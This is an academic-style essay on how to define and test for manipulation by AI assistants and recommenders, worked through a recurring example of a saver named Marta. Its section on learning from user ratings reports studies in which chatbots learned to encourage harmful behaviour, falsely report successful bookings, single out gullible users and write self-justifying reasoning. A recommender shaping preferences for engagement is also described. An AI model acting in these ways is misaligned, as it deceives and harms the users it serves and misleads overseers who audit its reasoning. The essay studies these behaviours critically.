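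Klenk's test is to ask whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends users messages called "Mindful Moments". If its designers would have sent them anyway, to keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. (The paper prints "no" as the incriminating answer here, but its definition requires "yes".)

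This question is unusually easy to answer for an A/B test, because the software compared only sales. It would have kept the countdown whether or not the countdown gave Marta useful information. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* accordingly restates the indifference account in terms of a design's function, which the design can have without anyone intending it.

But the software would have been just as indifferent if the winning page had been a clear table of interest rates and penalties, so on Klenk's account that page would be manipulative too. Klenk accepts that many commercial interactions count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That reply is consistent, but it makes the account unsuitable as the basis for a ban. Such a ban would prohibit sound advice from an assistant that learned to give it only because users rated it highly.

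The encyclopedia's remaining suggestion is that an algorithm would be manipulative if its designer did not do enough to stop it from interacting with users in manipulative ways. Graff makes a similar proposal but avoids the word "manipulation" and treats the wrong as a kind of negligence. On this view, online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it.

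Both proposals are useful for deciding who is responsible, but neither replaces a process test, because designers can't take care to avoid manipulative ways of interacting until they know which ways are manipulative.

### Influence that persists because it works

A definition that makes no reference to the influencer's mental state needs another way to exclude accidental influence. In Graff's example, Alice feels anxious about staying at home after scrolling through photos of her friends at parties. Her friend Brandon happens to message her about a concert, and she agrees to go without thinking clearly. His message has the same effect as a well-timed advertisement, but he doesn't know about her mood and hasn't manipulated her.

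Pepp and colleagues, whose definition Graff quotes, address this by counting something as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way partly explains why it happened. Brandon would have sent the same message whatever Alice's mood, so his message doesn't count. The countdown is on Marta's screen because it gets people to sign up, so it can count. The encyclopedia groups this proposal with views that machines manipulate in a looser sense, but in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues describe their view as "intention-free". *AI Deception* (2023) similarly defines deception without requiring a goal of producing false beliefs. The false beliefs must instead be systematically related to some outcome that the system's training or functioning promotes.

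Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain a particular output of a complex self-learning algorithm. This is a serious problem for someone asking why a user saw a certain advertisement, but less so for someone studying a general pattern of behavior. A researcher who can train the system with and without a particular reward can find out whether the reward produced the pattern, even if nobody understands how the network works.

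Klenk's 2022 chapter gives another argument for defining manipulation without reference to the influencer's mind. Othello's false belief about his wife would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, but if the belief had come from a bad dream, it would be tragic and not manipulated. Klenk infers that behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the source of the influence has a mind. For a rule based on this account, the difficulty becomes deciding what users are entitled to.

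### Four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not choose one definition. All four axes are hard to measure.

A system *intends* a behavior, as they use the word, if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. The definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as a single deception by a system trying random actions during training. One set of criteria, from Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. To check whether the system foresaw the result, a tester needs access to the system's model of the world, which language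 models don't store in any readily accessible form.

Another test for intent is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether it adapts. If it switches to tactics that preserve its influence over people, that looks like planning. But a definition of intent based only on behavior may be very easy to meet. The A/B testing software might also pass this test, since it would replace the countdown as soon as another page sold more.

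The definition could matter in law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes using incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users, but users may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. It might be how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is there.

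*Harm* is part of an outcome test and has to be measured against a baseline. If the baseline is how the person was before, learning something from the news counts as harm.

Incentives are the most promising criterion for identifying manipulation by machines, because they depend on how the system learns. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so increases its reward during training.

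### How an incentive to influence someone arises

Suppose a video app shows Marta one finance video a day, and its recommender system earns one point for each minute she watches. She watches a calm video for 10 minutes. She watches an alarming video about a market crash for only 8 minutes, but it worries her so much that she watches 14 minutes a day for the rest of the week, whatever the app shows her. The table compares two five-day weeks, one with only calm videos and one that starts with the alarming video and continues with calm ones.

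| What the system adds up | Calm videos only | Alarming video first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first day | 10 | 8 |
| Minutes over five days | 50 | 64 |
| Minutes over five days, assuming that videos never affect her mood | 50 | 48 |

A system that counts only the first day does best with the calm video. If it counts all five days, it gains 14 points by worrying Marta. The gain comes from the change in her mood, without which the alarming video would lose 2 points (last row).

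*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes how to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which maps a system's decisions, the relevant features of its environment and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here the path runs from the choice of video, through Marta's mood, to the minutes she watches, so the system has an incentive to control her mood even though the diagram doesn't represent any intention.

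The table also suggests two remedies. Developers can reward only short-term results, but this may encourage clickbait, which is partly why some platforms considered longer-term measures. Or they can train the system as if its choices had no effect on the user's state, as in the last row. In practice, the diagram is hard to draw because someone has to separate Marta's beliefs from her preferences, and the system may not represent her in those terms.

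An incentive to influence people is also neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The recommender might never learn to worry Marta, even if doing so would increase its reward. A language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating novels and internet posts, without any reward for influencing the reader. Incentives to influence people can also be harmless. Software that chooses maths exercises needs an incentive to change what students believe, so a definition based on incentives alone would classify good teaching software as manipulative. Auditors can use incentives to decide where to look, but they still need an account of which kinds of influence are manipulative.

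### Learning to manipulate from user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether chatbots would act on such an incentive. Companies can collect "thumbs up" ratings from users for free, and training on them rewards whatever earns approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the top group and fewer like the bottom group.

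They wrote no manipulative tactics into the reward. The conversations began from about 128,000 different starting points in four settings:

- *Therapy:* Users wanted approval for harmful behavior such as gambling or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- *Bookings:* The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
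- *Advice:* Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- *Politics:* Users asked about political issues. The chatbot learned to agree strongly even with extreme opinions.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they might rate harmful replies highly. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, the user profiles described gameable people as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot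 learned to use that too. When nothing distinguished the users in advance, it had to work out who was gameable during the conversation and made more errors, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Common remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

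Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. The researchers had not used such reasoning in training, but it still shifted to defend whatever the training rewarded. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers. If an auditor took the reasoning at face value, a chatbot that encouraged a gambler might pass Noggle's 1996 test, because it would appear to believe that the gambler needed encouragement.

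The experiment shows that manipulation can arise without a designer choosing it, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers picked settings where they expected trouble. Some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently failed and risky choices that reliably turned out enjoyable. Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. That makes the general mechanism more credible, though misleading someone about code is much less serious than encouraging an addiction.

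The results also affect what counts as sufficient care. They make it much harder for a company to argue convincingly that it could not have foreseen a chatbot learning to target gullible users.

### Process tests without a state of mind

Some process tests depend on what the influencer thinks. These include Noggle's 1996 account, Mills's account, and Belohrad's view that manipulators misrepresent their intentions. If a machine has no relevant thoughts, or none that anyone can read reliably, these tests cannot determine whether it manipulates.

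Other accounts of manipulation need only minor changes to cover unintended manipulation. Hidden influence depends on what the user can notice, and pressure depends on the consequences the user faces for refusing. The trickery account works if it uses an objective standard to judge which beliefs and emotions are faulty. Accounts on which manipulation makes people's reasoning worse also work once words such as "intentionally" are removed. All of these accounts can class the false countdown as manipulative. They can also class the invented booking as manipulative, except for the pressure account, which hardly applies to it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a definition based on hidden influence, under which an AI system manipulates users if it covertly steers them toward an objective hidden from them.

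Without an intention requirement, accidents like Brandon's message would count as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues' condition is probably the best way to exclude them, since it concerns the origin of the behavior rather than a mind. Auditors would need training records or controlled comparisons to apply it. Without those, they could look for a pattern across many conversations, which would at least rule out isolated accidents.

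A design standard may not need to exempt every accident. If a model gives users a false deadline by mistake, the developer should still correct it. Some existing law doesn't require proof of intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent either, although courts treat proof of it as important evidence. A regulator could likewise order the savings app to remove the countdown without proving intent, then consider who knew about it when deciding on a fine.

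## What exactly would an outcome test measure?

An outcome test can check for harm or for a change that the person would not endorse. These are different tests, though they often give the same result because most people dislike changes that hurt them.

Suppose Marta asks the assistant to help her become bolder with money, and it does. She buys shares that she would once have avoided and loses £2,000. She is still glad that she became bolder, so the influence fails only the harm test. Now suppose that Marta has always refused to invest in tobacco companies. Over several months, the assistant treats this objection as trivial until she drops it, and she moves to a fund full of tobacco shares that earns her an extra £500. When she notices how she has changed, she dislikes it, so the influence fails the endorsement test even though it made her richer.

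Someone might reply that the assistant did harm Marta in the tobacco case, because living by her principles was one of her interests. So the harm test needs an account of her interests, as well as something to compare her situation with.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They generalise this to a comparison with any chosen default action. If *W* stands for the person's welfare, then:

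*harm = W(baseline) − W(actual), or zero if that is negative*

Suppose the assistant invents the midnight deadline, and Marta keeps her money in the locked fund for five years and ends up with £12,760. Suppose also that a plain comparison of the two funds would have led her to the same choice, and that a rival company sells a locked fund that pays 6% on otherwise identical terms. The table uses her final balance as the measure of her welfare.

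| Baseline | What Marta would have chosen | Her balance after five years | Effect of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | The open fund | £11,590 | £1,170 better off |
| **Neutral advice** (a plain comparison) | The locked fund | £12,760 | No difference |
| **Best available advice** (a search of the whole market) | The rival's fund | £13,380 | £620 worse off |

The lie counts as harmful only against the best-advice baseline. If Marta withdraws everything after a year, the other two baselines give opposite results. She is £430 worse off than with no advice, but no worse off than with neutral advice, which would have led her to the same penalty.

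The test measures something different with each baseline. Comparing with no advice shows the effect of having the assistant at all, while comparing with neutral advice isolates the effect of its persuasion. The best-advice baseline holds the assistant to the standard of an excellent financial adviser, so many ordinary conversations would count as harmful even though nobody did anything wrong.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think the right baseline depends on the setting. On their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is both worse than an alternative and below a default level of welfare. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has merely failed to benefit him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new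 clubs every season, he could reasonably say Batman had harmed him. Similarly, they think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

By the same reasoning, Marta could complain about missing the rival's fund if she was paying an independent adviser to search the market, but she would have a weaker complaint against the savings company's own assistant. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they see it as an advantage that their definition shows exactly where people disagree. A company that has to follow a standard would still need to know in advance which default applies, so the standard would have to specify one for each kind of product.

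Simple subtraction also goes wrong when something else was about to cause the same harm. Suppose a salesman was going to phone Marta that afternoon with the same false deadline. She would then have paid the penalty even without the assistant, so subtraction gives a harm of zero, even though the assistant's lie cost her £430. Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers and colleagues deal with it by holding some of the actual facts fixed, in this case that the salesman never sold her anything, and then asking what would have happened without the lie. An outcome test needs some adjustment of this kind, or a company could defend a manipulative assistant by pointing out that a competitor's assistant would have done the same.

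### Who decides what Marta's interests are?

Marta's bank balance is only a rough stand-in for her welfare. Beckers and colleagues say that anyone who alleges harm has to justify the measure of welfare they use, which need not be the measure held by the person allegedly harmed. For instance, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may make sense to use the parent's measure. For adults, there are three main measures, which can give different results. We can compare them in the earlier case where Marta doesn't know that her employer is about to close, if we also suppose that she wants the highest possible return.

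If her interests are whatever she currently prefers, the locked fund serves them. This view respects her authority over her own life, and she can report her preferences herself. But her preferences may rest on ignorance, and the assistant may be able to change them. An assistant that talked her into wanting less could then claim to have made her better off.

If Marta's interests are what she would prefer with full information, the open fund serves them, because she is about to need the money. This definition explains why a false belief can damage her interests even while she is content. However, nobody can observe what a fully informed Marta would want, and someone has to decide which facts she should know and how much they would change her.

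On an objective list view, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list might include health, friendship and financial security. A test based on this view can detect harm to someone who is happy with a bad situation, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) raises a related worry about future technology for reshaping people's brain activity, arguing that an authority with an official ideal of acceptable experience would be deciding what sorts of minds people may have. If the list includes knowledge or autonomy, the false deadline harms Marta as soon as she believes it, and the harm test then detects much of what a process test is meant to detect.

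Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences in well-being. They accept that an AI system can only estimate well-being imperfectly. A regulator could instead count only losses that are bad on nearly any view, such as lost savings or physical injury. That would avoid most of the philosophical dispute, but it would miss cases like the tobacco shares.

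### Measuring changes in what people want

An endorsement test has to establish what the influence changed, so it also needs a baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that, before releasing a recommender, developers predict how it will change users' preferences. Their method trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model learns to infer users' preferences from these records, then simulates how those preferences would develop under the new system.

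Next, the developers need to decide which changes are suspicious. The paper defines "safe shifts" as changes that the developers are willing to trust, and measures how far a recommender departs from them by valuing the same content twice:

*distance = the sum, over everything the user chooses, of (its value to the user as the recommender has shaped them − its value to the user after a safe shift)*

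Suppose a video app has given Marta a taste for alarming finance videos, so that each is now worth 4 points to her. If her tastes had followed a safe shift, each would be worth 1 point. After she watches five of them, the distance is 5 × (4 − 1) = 15. If the app hadn't affected her tastes, the distance would be zero.

The simplest definition of a safe shift is no change in people's preferences, but this makes all learning suspect. The alternative is a "natural" shift, which is how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers approximate it with a recommender that shows content at random.

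The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could know exactly. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but the content that users chose under its influence was worth −0.08 by their original preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed naturally. When the researchers trained a recommender to do well on all three measures, engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

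The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by changing people's preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this. The measure also detects changes in preferences but not whether people would reject them. A language app that led Marta to love Italian films might score as badly as the system that got her hooked on market crashes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless changes, and treat a large distance as a reason to investigate.

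Kanwal and Tran build on this idea by limiting both how much a person's preferences change in total and how fast. Their baseline depends on the setting, so they might compare a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They check separately for endorsement by asking whether the person, judging by their final preferences, would have wanted things to go differently. This check is difficult to rely on because the system may have produced those preferences.

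### When the influence produces the approval

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the target of advertising to a man attacked by demons that make him long for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. The man will presumably be pleased to get his chamber pot, but his pleasure is little evidence of whether the demons treated him well.

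Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of this problem. Standard models of AI decision-making use a fixed reward function, which gives a score to whatever the system does. In the 2024 model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. Two definitions follow:

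- A system *influences* a person's reward function if that function develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing.
- A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, and scores the first day at −100. But that day turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further day at +100. Suppose a day without them scores zero. The table gives the total for five days of conspiracy theories, depending on whose evaluation counts.

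| Whose evaluation counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| **Bob before the influence** | 5 × −100 = −500 |
| **Bob as he is at the start of each day** | −100 + (4 × 100) = +300 |
| **Bob afterwards** | 5 × 100 = +500 |
| **Bob as he would have been without the system** | 5 × −100 = −500 |

Leaving Bob alone scores zero. If the system is scored on his approval each day, it does better by converting him, provided it has at least three days. If only his final approval counts, one day is enough. Bob sincerely approves at the end, but only because of the influence he is evaluating.

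It isn't clear that the earlier Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, Bob might hate exercise until the system gets him to try it, and then love it. Earlier approval can also be a poor guide. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, with his approval in advance, but he would then hate the life and regret the change.

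Under idealised endorsement, the standard is what Bob would approve of if he were well informed and unbiased. This standard might settle the conspiracy case, but someone has to choose which version of Bob counts as ideal. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover his "true" reward function from his inconsistent feedback, or even that he has one.

The paper also considers a much stricter rule, which allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. In the conspiracy example, this rule permits only inaction. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts and finds that each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

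Fekete reaches a similar conclusion about technology that would change people's brains directly. Giving the earlier self an absolute veto would prevent people from having transformations they deliberately seek. But if the later self decides, almost any intervention can look successful, because the later self's contentment is one of the intervention's effects and so cannot serve as a separate check on whether the intervention was good.

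Later opinions are still some evidence. If Bob came to regret his conversion, that would be fairly strong evidence against the system, because he would be rejecting the influence despite its effects on him. His approval would be weaker evidence, particularly if the system changed the values he bases it on.

An endorsement test also depends on what the person is approving of. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that people have "preference-change preferences", which concern how their preferences change as well as where they end up. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, which changes them without their permission. Marta might like being bolder with money and still object if the assistant had made her bolder by secretly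 flattering her. An endorsement test that counted this objection would include a process test, as would one that counted her resentment of the profitable lie.

### Actual and expected effects

Either version of the outcome test can apply to what happened or to what was likely to happen. Richens and colleagues distinguish the harm an action caused, given the result, from the harm one should expect before taking it. Expected harm is the sum of the harm in each possible future multiplied by the probability of that future.

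Suppose there is a 90% chance that Marta will leave her money alone for five years and a 10% chance that she will withdraw everything after one. Recommending the locked fund instead of the open fund then has an expected benefit of 0.9 × £1,170 = £1,053 and an expected harm of 0.1 × £430 = £43. (This ignores that the gain would arrive four years later than the loss.) The actual harm will be either nothing or £430, but the assistant has only the expected figure to guide it while it is speaking.

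Keeping harm and benefit separate matters because an average can hide people who are made worse off. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but the second kills some patients who would have survived without it. A standard could reflect this by giving harm extra weight. In Marta's case, harm would have to count more than 24 times as much as benefit for the locked fund to be the worse recommendation.

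Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage it. The assistant could multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises risk never makes the $10 trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

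Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though prescribing the drug was the right decision. Actual harm may be a good basis for compensating such patients, or for finding out that a product is more dangerous than anyone thought, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the doctor, or an AI assistant, behaved properly.

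A test of expected effects has to specify whose information it uses. Suppose Marta's job was at risk and she would have said so if asked. An assistant that never asked might estimate a 10% chance of early withdrawal when the real risk was much higher. It would be better for the test to include whatever the assistant could reasonably have found out, because a test based only on what it knew would reward it for not asking.

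Looking at expected effects can also show a harm from lying that may not appear in Marta's own result. Suppose 100 savers talk to the assistant, and ten of them know that they will need their money within a year. If the assistant explains the penalty, those ten can choose the open fund. If it hurries all 100 into the locked fund with a false deadline, the ten lose £430 each, an average of £43 across all 100 savers. The other 90 may do equally well either way, but the assistant couldn't know which group a saver was in, and its lie kept savers from using what they knew about themselves.

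## Which ordinary persuasion would a process test wrongly forbid?

A process test would forbid the false deadline without any calculation of who gained and who lost. The worry is that it would also forbid a lot of influence that nobody minds. Philosophers usually press this worry with counterexamples, in an argument that runs as follows:

1. Much everyday influence works by nonrational means.
2. Much of that influence is innocent.
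3. So the use of nonrational means is not enough to make influence manipulative.

The argument is a problem for any test that permits persuasion only by giving reasons. It does not excuse the false deadline, because a lie told to hurry someone is not innocent.

"Innocent" could mean that the influence isn't manipulation at all, or that it is harmless manipulation. The distinction matters a good deal for a definition but very little for a ban, because a rule that forbids harmless behavior is a bad rule whether or not the behavior counts as manipulation.

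### The everyday cases

Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, examines the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to discourage smoking with vivid images on cigarette packets, which may tell smokers nothing new. She guesses that most people would approve of this influence or at least not object to it. Protecting public health is the agency's job, and the images counter the tobacco companies' own advertising, which doesn't rely on argument either. But some smokers would certainly object, and the public might see the images as scare tactics by a powerful government. She therefore recommends testing how people perceive such a campaign before it starts.

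Moral persuasion often relies on imagination. A parent whose child has taken a friend's toy may ask how the child would feel if someone took theirs. This appeals to feelings more than facts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to believe that all such appeals to the Golden Rule are manipulative.

Dressing well for an interview is an awkward example for trickery accounts as well as bypass accounts. As the encyclopedia notes, an interviewer can learn almost nothing from one smart outfit about what the candidate is like from day to day. If the outfit improves the interviewer's opinion, that opinion is poorly founded. Yet Cohen points out that a candidate who wore just anything would seem foolish, and perhaps disrespectful.

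A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two figures express the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival figure. This influence is not obviously innocent. Blumenthal-Barby thinks the patient's view of it would probably depend on how someone described it. Patients might object if they learned that the surgeon chose the figure to make them more likely to consent. They might not mind if they heard that the surgeon thought the operation suited their goals and didn't want to frighten them, though both descriptions could be true of the same surgeon.

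A process test would also forbid some small, everyday social gestures. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. For example, a host might laugh a little too readily at a nervous guest's joke. Explaining to the guest why there is no reason to be nervous would probably make things worse.

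A design standard could still work with one or two unusual exceptions, but these exceptions include most of the ways people are pleasant to each other.

### Romance and autonomy

People often favor process tests because they think nonrational influence undermines autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own life. In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss uses romance to argue that when manipulation and deception are wrong, the reason has relatively little to do with autonomy.

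Buss argues, first, that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices. Everyone's choices depend on upbringing, circumstances and gaps in their knowledge, yet we still regard people as governing themselves, and she thinks influence from another person is no different. Second, she argues that well-informed people who govern themselves would not reject all such influence. Falling in love often involves behavior that could fairly count as manipulation, and may even require it, but few people would want to give up falling in love.

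Blumenthal-Barby doubts the first part. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery without knowing the risks. The patient is merely ignorant if the operation is so new that nobody knows them, but if the doctor hid them to get consent, the doctor has imposed their will on the patient, who would presumably object.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, raise a similar objection using one of Buss's own examples, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes deceives Cordelia about his love and his intentions, and abandons her once she has fallen for him. Her choice seemed justified to her, which on their reading of Buss is enough to make it autonomous. They reply that whether a mistaken choice is autonomous depends on how the person came to be mistaken. Columbus was wrong about reaching India, but he knew he was taking a gamble, so the choice was still his own. Cordelia trusted Johannes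 to tell the truth about himself, which gave him control over the beliefs she relied on.

The second part of Buss's argument doesn't extend far beyond romance. Blumenthal-Barby says she might not mind if her husband used his charisma to get her to take out the garbage, but might well mind if her doctor used it to get her to take a medication.

Buss makes a good case for charm and a weaker one for lies. Martin and Strudler agree with her that seduction can be acceptable, and they even accept some deception, such as inventing a story to get a friend to the airport, where his wife is arriving home from military service. These examples suggest that a process test should allow nonrational influence that the person would welcome, but not that Marta's assistant may charm her into a savings fund.

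### The same cases with an assistant

For each of four everyday cases, the table gives a version involving Marta's assistant and shows what the assistant could still do if a rule allowed it to influence her only by giving reasons.

| Between people | From the assistant | What the rule would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling at a clerk | A warm tone | A neutral tone, which also affects her |
| A graphic smoking warning | When Marta is about to send money to a fraudster, the story of a teacher who lost her home to the same fraud | The number of victims and their average loss |
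| A friendly pat on the shoulder | A pep talk that she asked for before a meeting about her pay | A list of reasons why she deserves a raise |
| Giving the survival rate first | Listing one fund above another | Nothing, since one of them has to come first |

Nobody could follow this rule completely, and a developer who tried would probably produce an assistant whose answers are long and legalistic. Marta might not finish reading the fraud figures, which are the part she needs most.

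Other process tests would forbid fewer and different things. A test for hidden influence would allow the pep talk and the teacher's story, because Marta can see what the assistant is doing. It would less clearly allow the order of the list. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas cites a 2016 experiment in which Kroese and colleagues repositioned food to influence what people picked. Only 3 of the 91 people exposed to this could correctly identify it afterwards. A pressure test would allow all four of the assistant's behaviors, unless the assistant continued the pep talk after Marta asked it to stop.

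### "Some framing is unavoidable"

Much of the debate about these cases concerns nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to make better choices, such as putting the healthiest food in a cafeteria at eye level.

Some defenders of nudges say that people often can't avoid framing a choice. The cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and the surgeon has to give only one of the two figures or start with one. If some influence is inevitable, they argue, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative.

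The encyclopedia replies with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. The train is so full that he is bound to bump into people. He sees a rival for the job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as the doors close. Some accidental bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. Likewise, every list has a first item, but that doesn't justify choosing that item in order to steer the reader.

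This is a good reply, but Jones can easily behave well by not aiming at people. The surgeon knows what effect each figure has and must still begin with one of them. An assistant has the same difficulty even if it picks a sensible rule for ordering the funds, because sorting by interest rate puts the locked fund first, while sorting by ease of withdrawal puts the open fund first. It could order them at random, or ask Marta which feature matters more to her and sort by that.

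A sensible process test can't forbid framing that nobody can avoid, but the argument from inevitability leaves open which deliberate framings are acceptable.

### Nudges as recommendations

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the first premise of the counterexample argument, at least for nudges. He thinks most nudges work by giving people reasons, even if people don't consciously recognize them as reasons. As Douglas explains the view, people treat a prominent option as recommended, and following a recommendation is often rational. A patient who hears "90% survive" may take it as a sign that the surgeon favors the operation, and the surgeon's opinion is worth considering.

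There is some evidence for this in a 2006 study by McKenzie and colleagues. Some participants saw one of two options presented as the default, while others saw the same options with no default. Those who saw a default were more likely to say they chose as they did because it was "what the experimenters wanted".

Douglas objects that people may perceive a recommendation without recognising one. He imagines someone who finds receipts in the street and takes each as a recommendation to visit the shop that issued it. Even if somebody once dropped a receipt for that purpose, this person would be right only by luck. Shoppers may be in a similar position, because food at eye level catches their attention whether the staff put it there for their health or to make restocking quicker. If people were responding to the staff's advice, a nudge should work better once the staff explain their purpose. But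 Kroese and colleagues found that their food nudge worked equally well with and without an explanation, and studies of other nudges have had similar results.

This evidence isn't decisive. An explanation would also make little difference if people had already assumed that somebody was recommending the food.

Douglas's other objection is that defences of this kind may justify too much. He discusses a related argument by Andreas Schmidt, who holds that a mental shortcut is rational if it reliably helps a person achieve their own ends in their environment. On this view, a prison cafeteria that puts salad at eye level could be making prisoners more rational, since most of them presumably want to be healthy. But suppose the prisoners drink too little, so the staff spray a hormone into the air to make them thirsty. The staff tell them what they are doing and why, but the prisoners have nowhere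 else to eat. Thirst normally helps people achieve their ends, and these prisoners would be better off drinking more. Schmidt's argument therefore seems to imply that the spray also treats them as rational, which is hard to accept. Douglas thinks Levy's defence, on its most plausible reading, has the same consequence for some interventions of this type.

Another worry remains even if nudges give good reasons. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well, but that designers can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

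Levy's view is still useful for judging lists. If Marta reads first place as a recommendation, the assistant would be honest in putting the locked fund first because it suits her plans. Putting it first because it pays a commission would give her a false impression of why it is there, and a process test could forbid that without forbidding lists. But the view is much less useful for judging the warm tone and the pep talk, which don't recommend either fund.

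### When the person has agreed to it

Consent more easily justifies the pep talk. Marta asked for encouragement and knows she is getting it, so a test that forbids it protects her from something she wants. The encyclopedia suggests something similar about feints in sport and plays that stir the audience's emotions. Even if these are manipulation, the setting may remove what would normally make them wrong.

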